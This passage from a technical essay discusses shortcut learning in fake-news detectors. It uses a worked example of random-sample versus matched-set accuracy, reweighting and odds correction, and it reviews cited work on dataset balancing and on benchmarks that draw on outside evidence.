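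Bansal and Sharma make a similar point about film reviews in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023). A rating such as "8/10" can mislead a classifier when the rest of the review is hostile, but it helps when the text is ambiguous. They propose estimating how much a feature affects the label and training the model to give it that much influence rather than none. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) adds that requiring features to behave identically across domains leaves a model with fewer usable features as domains are added. A model may lose a cue that works in health and diet news because the cue fails in politics.

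The opposing argument is that these regularities don't last. A website can close and reopen under another name, and what a detector learned about the old site won't help it recognise the new one. Topics change with events. *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (2025) attributes poor transfer partly to detectors' bias towards events in their training data, such as a US presidential election. Verhoeven and colleagues' detector also did worse on years outside its training data.

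Such a detector would also be unfair to accurate articles, because if it judged by publisher, it would flag every accurate report from those partisan sites. Bansal and Sharma's remedy doesn't settle this. They assume that a reader assigns the label after reading the text, so a rating in the text can affect the label, but the website that publishes a story doesn't affect whether the story is fabricated.

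### A detector that scores 90% and 60%

Suppose 20% of the articles a platform receives are fabricated. Nine in ten of the fabricated articles are about politics, and nine in ten of the real ones are about economics. A detector classifies 90% of a random sample correctly. On a matched set, with 200 real and 200 fabricated articles on each topic, it classifies 60% correctly.

| Articles | Correct in the matched set | Share of the platform's articles | Contribution to accuracy on the platform |
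|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, real | 195 of 200 (97.5%) | 72% | 70.20 points |
| Politics, real | 45 of 200 (22.5%) | 8% | 1.80 points |
| Economics, fabricated | 45 of 200 (22.5%) | 2% | 0.45 points |
| Politics, fabricated | 195 of 200 (97.5%) | 18% | 17.55 points |

The two scores are different averages of the same four success rates. If $a_{t,y}$ is the detector's accuracy on topic $t$ and provenance $y$, and $w_{t,y}$ is that group's share of the articles, then

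$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_{t,y}w_{t,y}\,a_{t,y}.$$

Giving each group a weight of 25% produces the 60%, and using the platform's real shares produces the 90%.

The 90% is the share of the platform's decisions that will be right while its mix of articles stays the same. The 60% is the detector's accuracy when topic gives no help. A rule that called every political article fake would also score 90% on the platform, but 50% on the matched set. The 90% also doesn't show how often the detector is wrong about real political stories. Out of every 1,000 articles, 80 are real political stories, and the detector flags 62 of them as fake.

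Reweighting can also predict what happens when the mix changes. If fabricators began to divide their articles equally between the two topics and real news stayed the same, accuracy would fall only to 84%, but the share of fabricated articles caught would fall from 90% to 60%. A random sample of 1,000 articles would give a poor forecast because it would contain only about 20 fabricated economic stories. The matched set has 200, which cuts the standard error of the detection rate for those stories from about nine percentage points to three.

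Medical researchers have checked this kind of correction against complete data. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo et al., 2024) tested a breast-cancer risk model on samples that included the patients who developed the disease and only some of those who didn't. The C-index, a measure related to AUC, was 0.61 in the samples and 0.65 in the full population. Weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of selection raised the sample figure to 0.65. Matching made the unweighted scores more biased, but weighting corrected that bias too.

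For news, the weights are harder to get because they require knowing how many political stories are fabricated, which fact-checkers' files don't show. The matched articles must also be typical of their groups. If the builder discarded every fabrication without a close real counterpart, weighting can't correct for their absence.

A detector can also score low on a matched set for reasons other than relying on the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues tested a language model on inference examples in which the two sentences shared most or all of their words but the first did not entail the second. The model got 93.6% right on examples from its usual benchmark and 56.2% on examples from a purpose-built test with unfamiliar grammar. Unfamiliar writing in a matched set could lower a fake-news detector's score in the same way.

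### Adding topic back separately

A platform can train its detector on matched articles and still use what it knows about topics. *Epigenome-wide discovery and evaluation of leukocyte DNA methylation markers*, a study of blood tests for bowel cancer, faced the same problem because its patients and controls matched on age and sex, which are real risk factors. It corrected the odds $O$ that the test gave each person. In terms of articles, with $M$ for the matched set, the correction is

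$$\ln O(\text{fake}\mid x,t)=\ln O_M(\text{fake}\mid x,t)-\ln O_M(\text{fake}\mid t)+\ln O(\text{fake}\mid t).$$

In the example, topic is independent of provenance in the matched set, so the middle term is zero. Suppose the matched detector gives an article a 60% probability of being fabricated, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. On the platform, 18 political articles are fabricated for every 8 that are real, so the odds for a political article rise to 3.4 to 1, or 77%. Only 2 economic articles are fabricated for every 72 that are real, so the probability for an economic article falls from 60% to 4%. The platform can see how much the topic contributes to the estimate and can update that part when the news changes. It could treat an outlet's record in the same way.

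Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, remove the shortcut from a model already trained on confounded data. They use a second language model to rewrite each text once for every value of the shortcut, then average the trained model's predictions over the versions. They prove that a plain average ranks texts as well as the best invariant predictor, though its probabilities can be wrong. The proof assumes that the label and the shortcut shape separate parts of the text, so it would not cover fabricators who write differently about politics than about economics.

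### When the texts give nothing away

Suppose a builder went on matching until every possible text was equally likely to be fabricated or real. Bayes' rule would then give

$$P(\text{fake}\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid\text{fake})\,P(\text{fake})}{p(x)}=P(\text{fake}).$$

The article's text would contain no information about the label, so a detector's AUC would be 0.5 regardless of model size or the amount of training data.

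Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) describe this limit in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, a reply to Gardner and colleagues. They give a tiny dataset in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels, but a model can still memorise the pairs. Balancing the pairs as well would remove that shortcut, along with everything a model could learn about the meaning of "not". They doubt that partial balancing can remove every shortcut and keep the signal. It can also strengthen other shortcuts. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reports that after researchers reweighted data to remove most correlations between single words and labels, the correlations for pairs of words grew stronger and the trained models remained biased.

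For sentiment, the limit is artificial because a review contains its author's opinion, but fabricated news can reach the limit naturally. A skilled fabricator's report that a council voted six to three may be word for word what an honest reporter would have written after such a vote. The edited Reuters articles came close to this case, and a detector that read only the text couldn't find the changes.

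A detector then needs evidence from outside the article, and the kind of evidence depends on the task. To check veracity, it can use the council's minutes to confirm whether the vote was six to three. The minutes can't show whether the writer attended the meeting or guessed the result correctly, so checking provenance requires evidence about the reporting, such as notes, phone records or a named witness who remembers the interview.

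A benchmark for such a detector should closely match the texts of real and fabricated articles but let the evidence about them differ. Its builders would still have to search equally hard for evidence on both classes. Otherwise, the detector could learn to associate fabrication with a less thorough search. If an equal search still finds less evidence for the fabricated articles, that difference is a consequence of fabrication, because an invented interview leaves no record.
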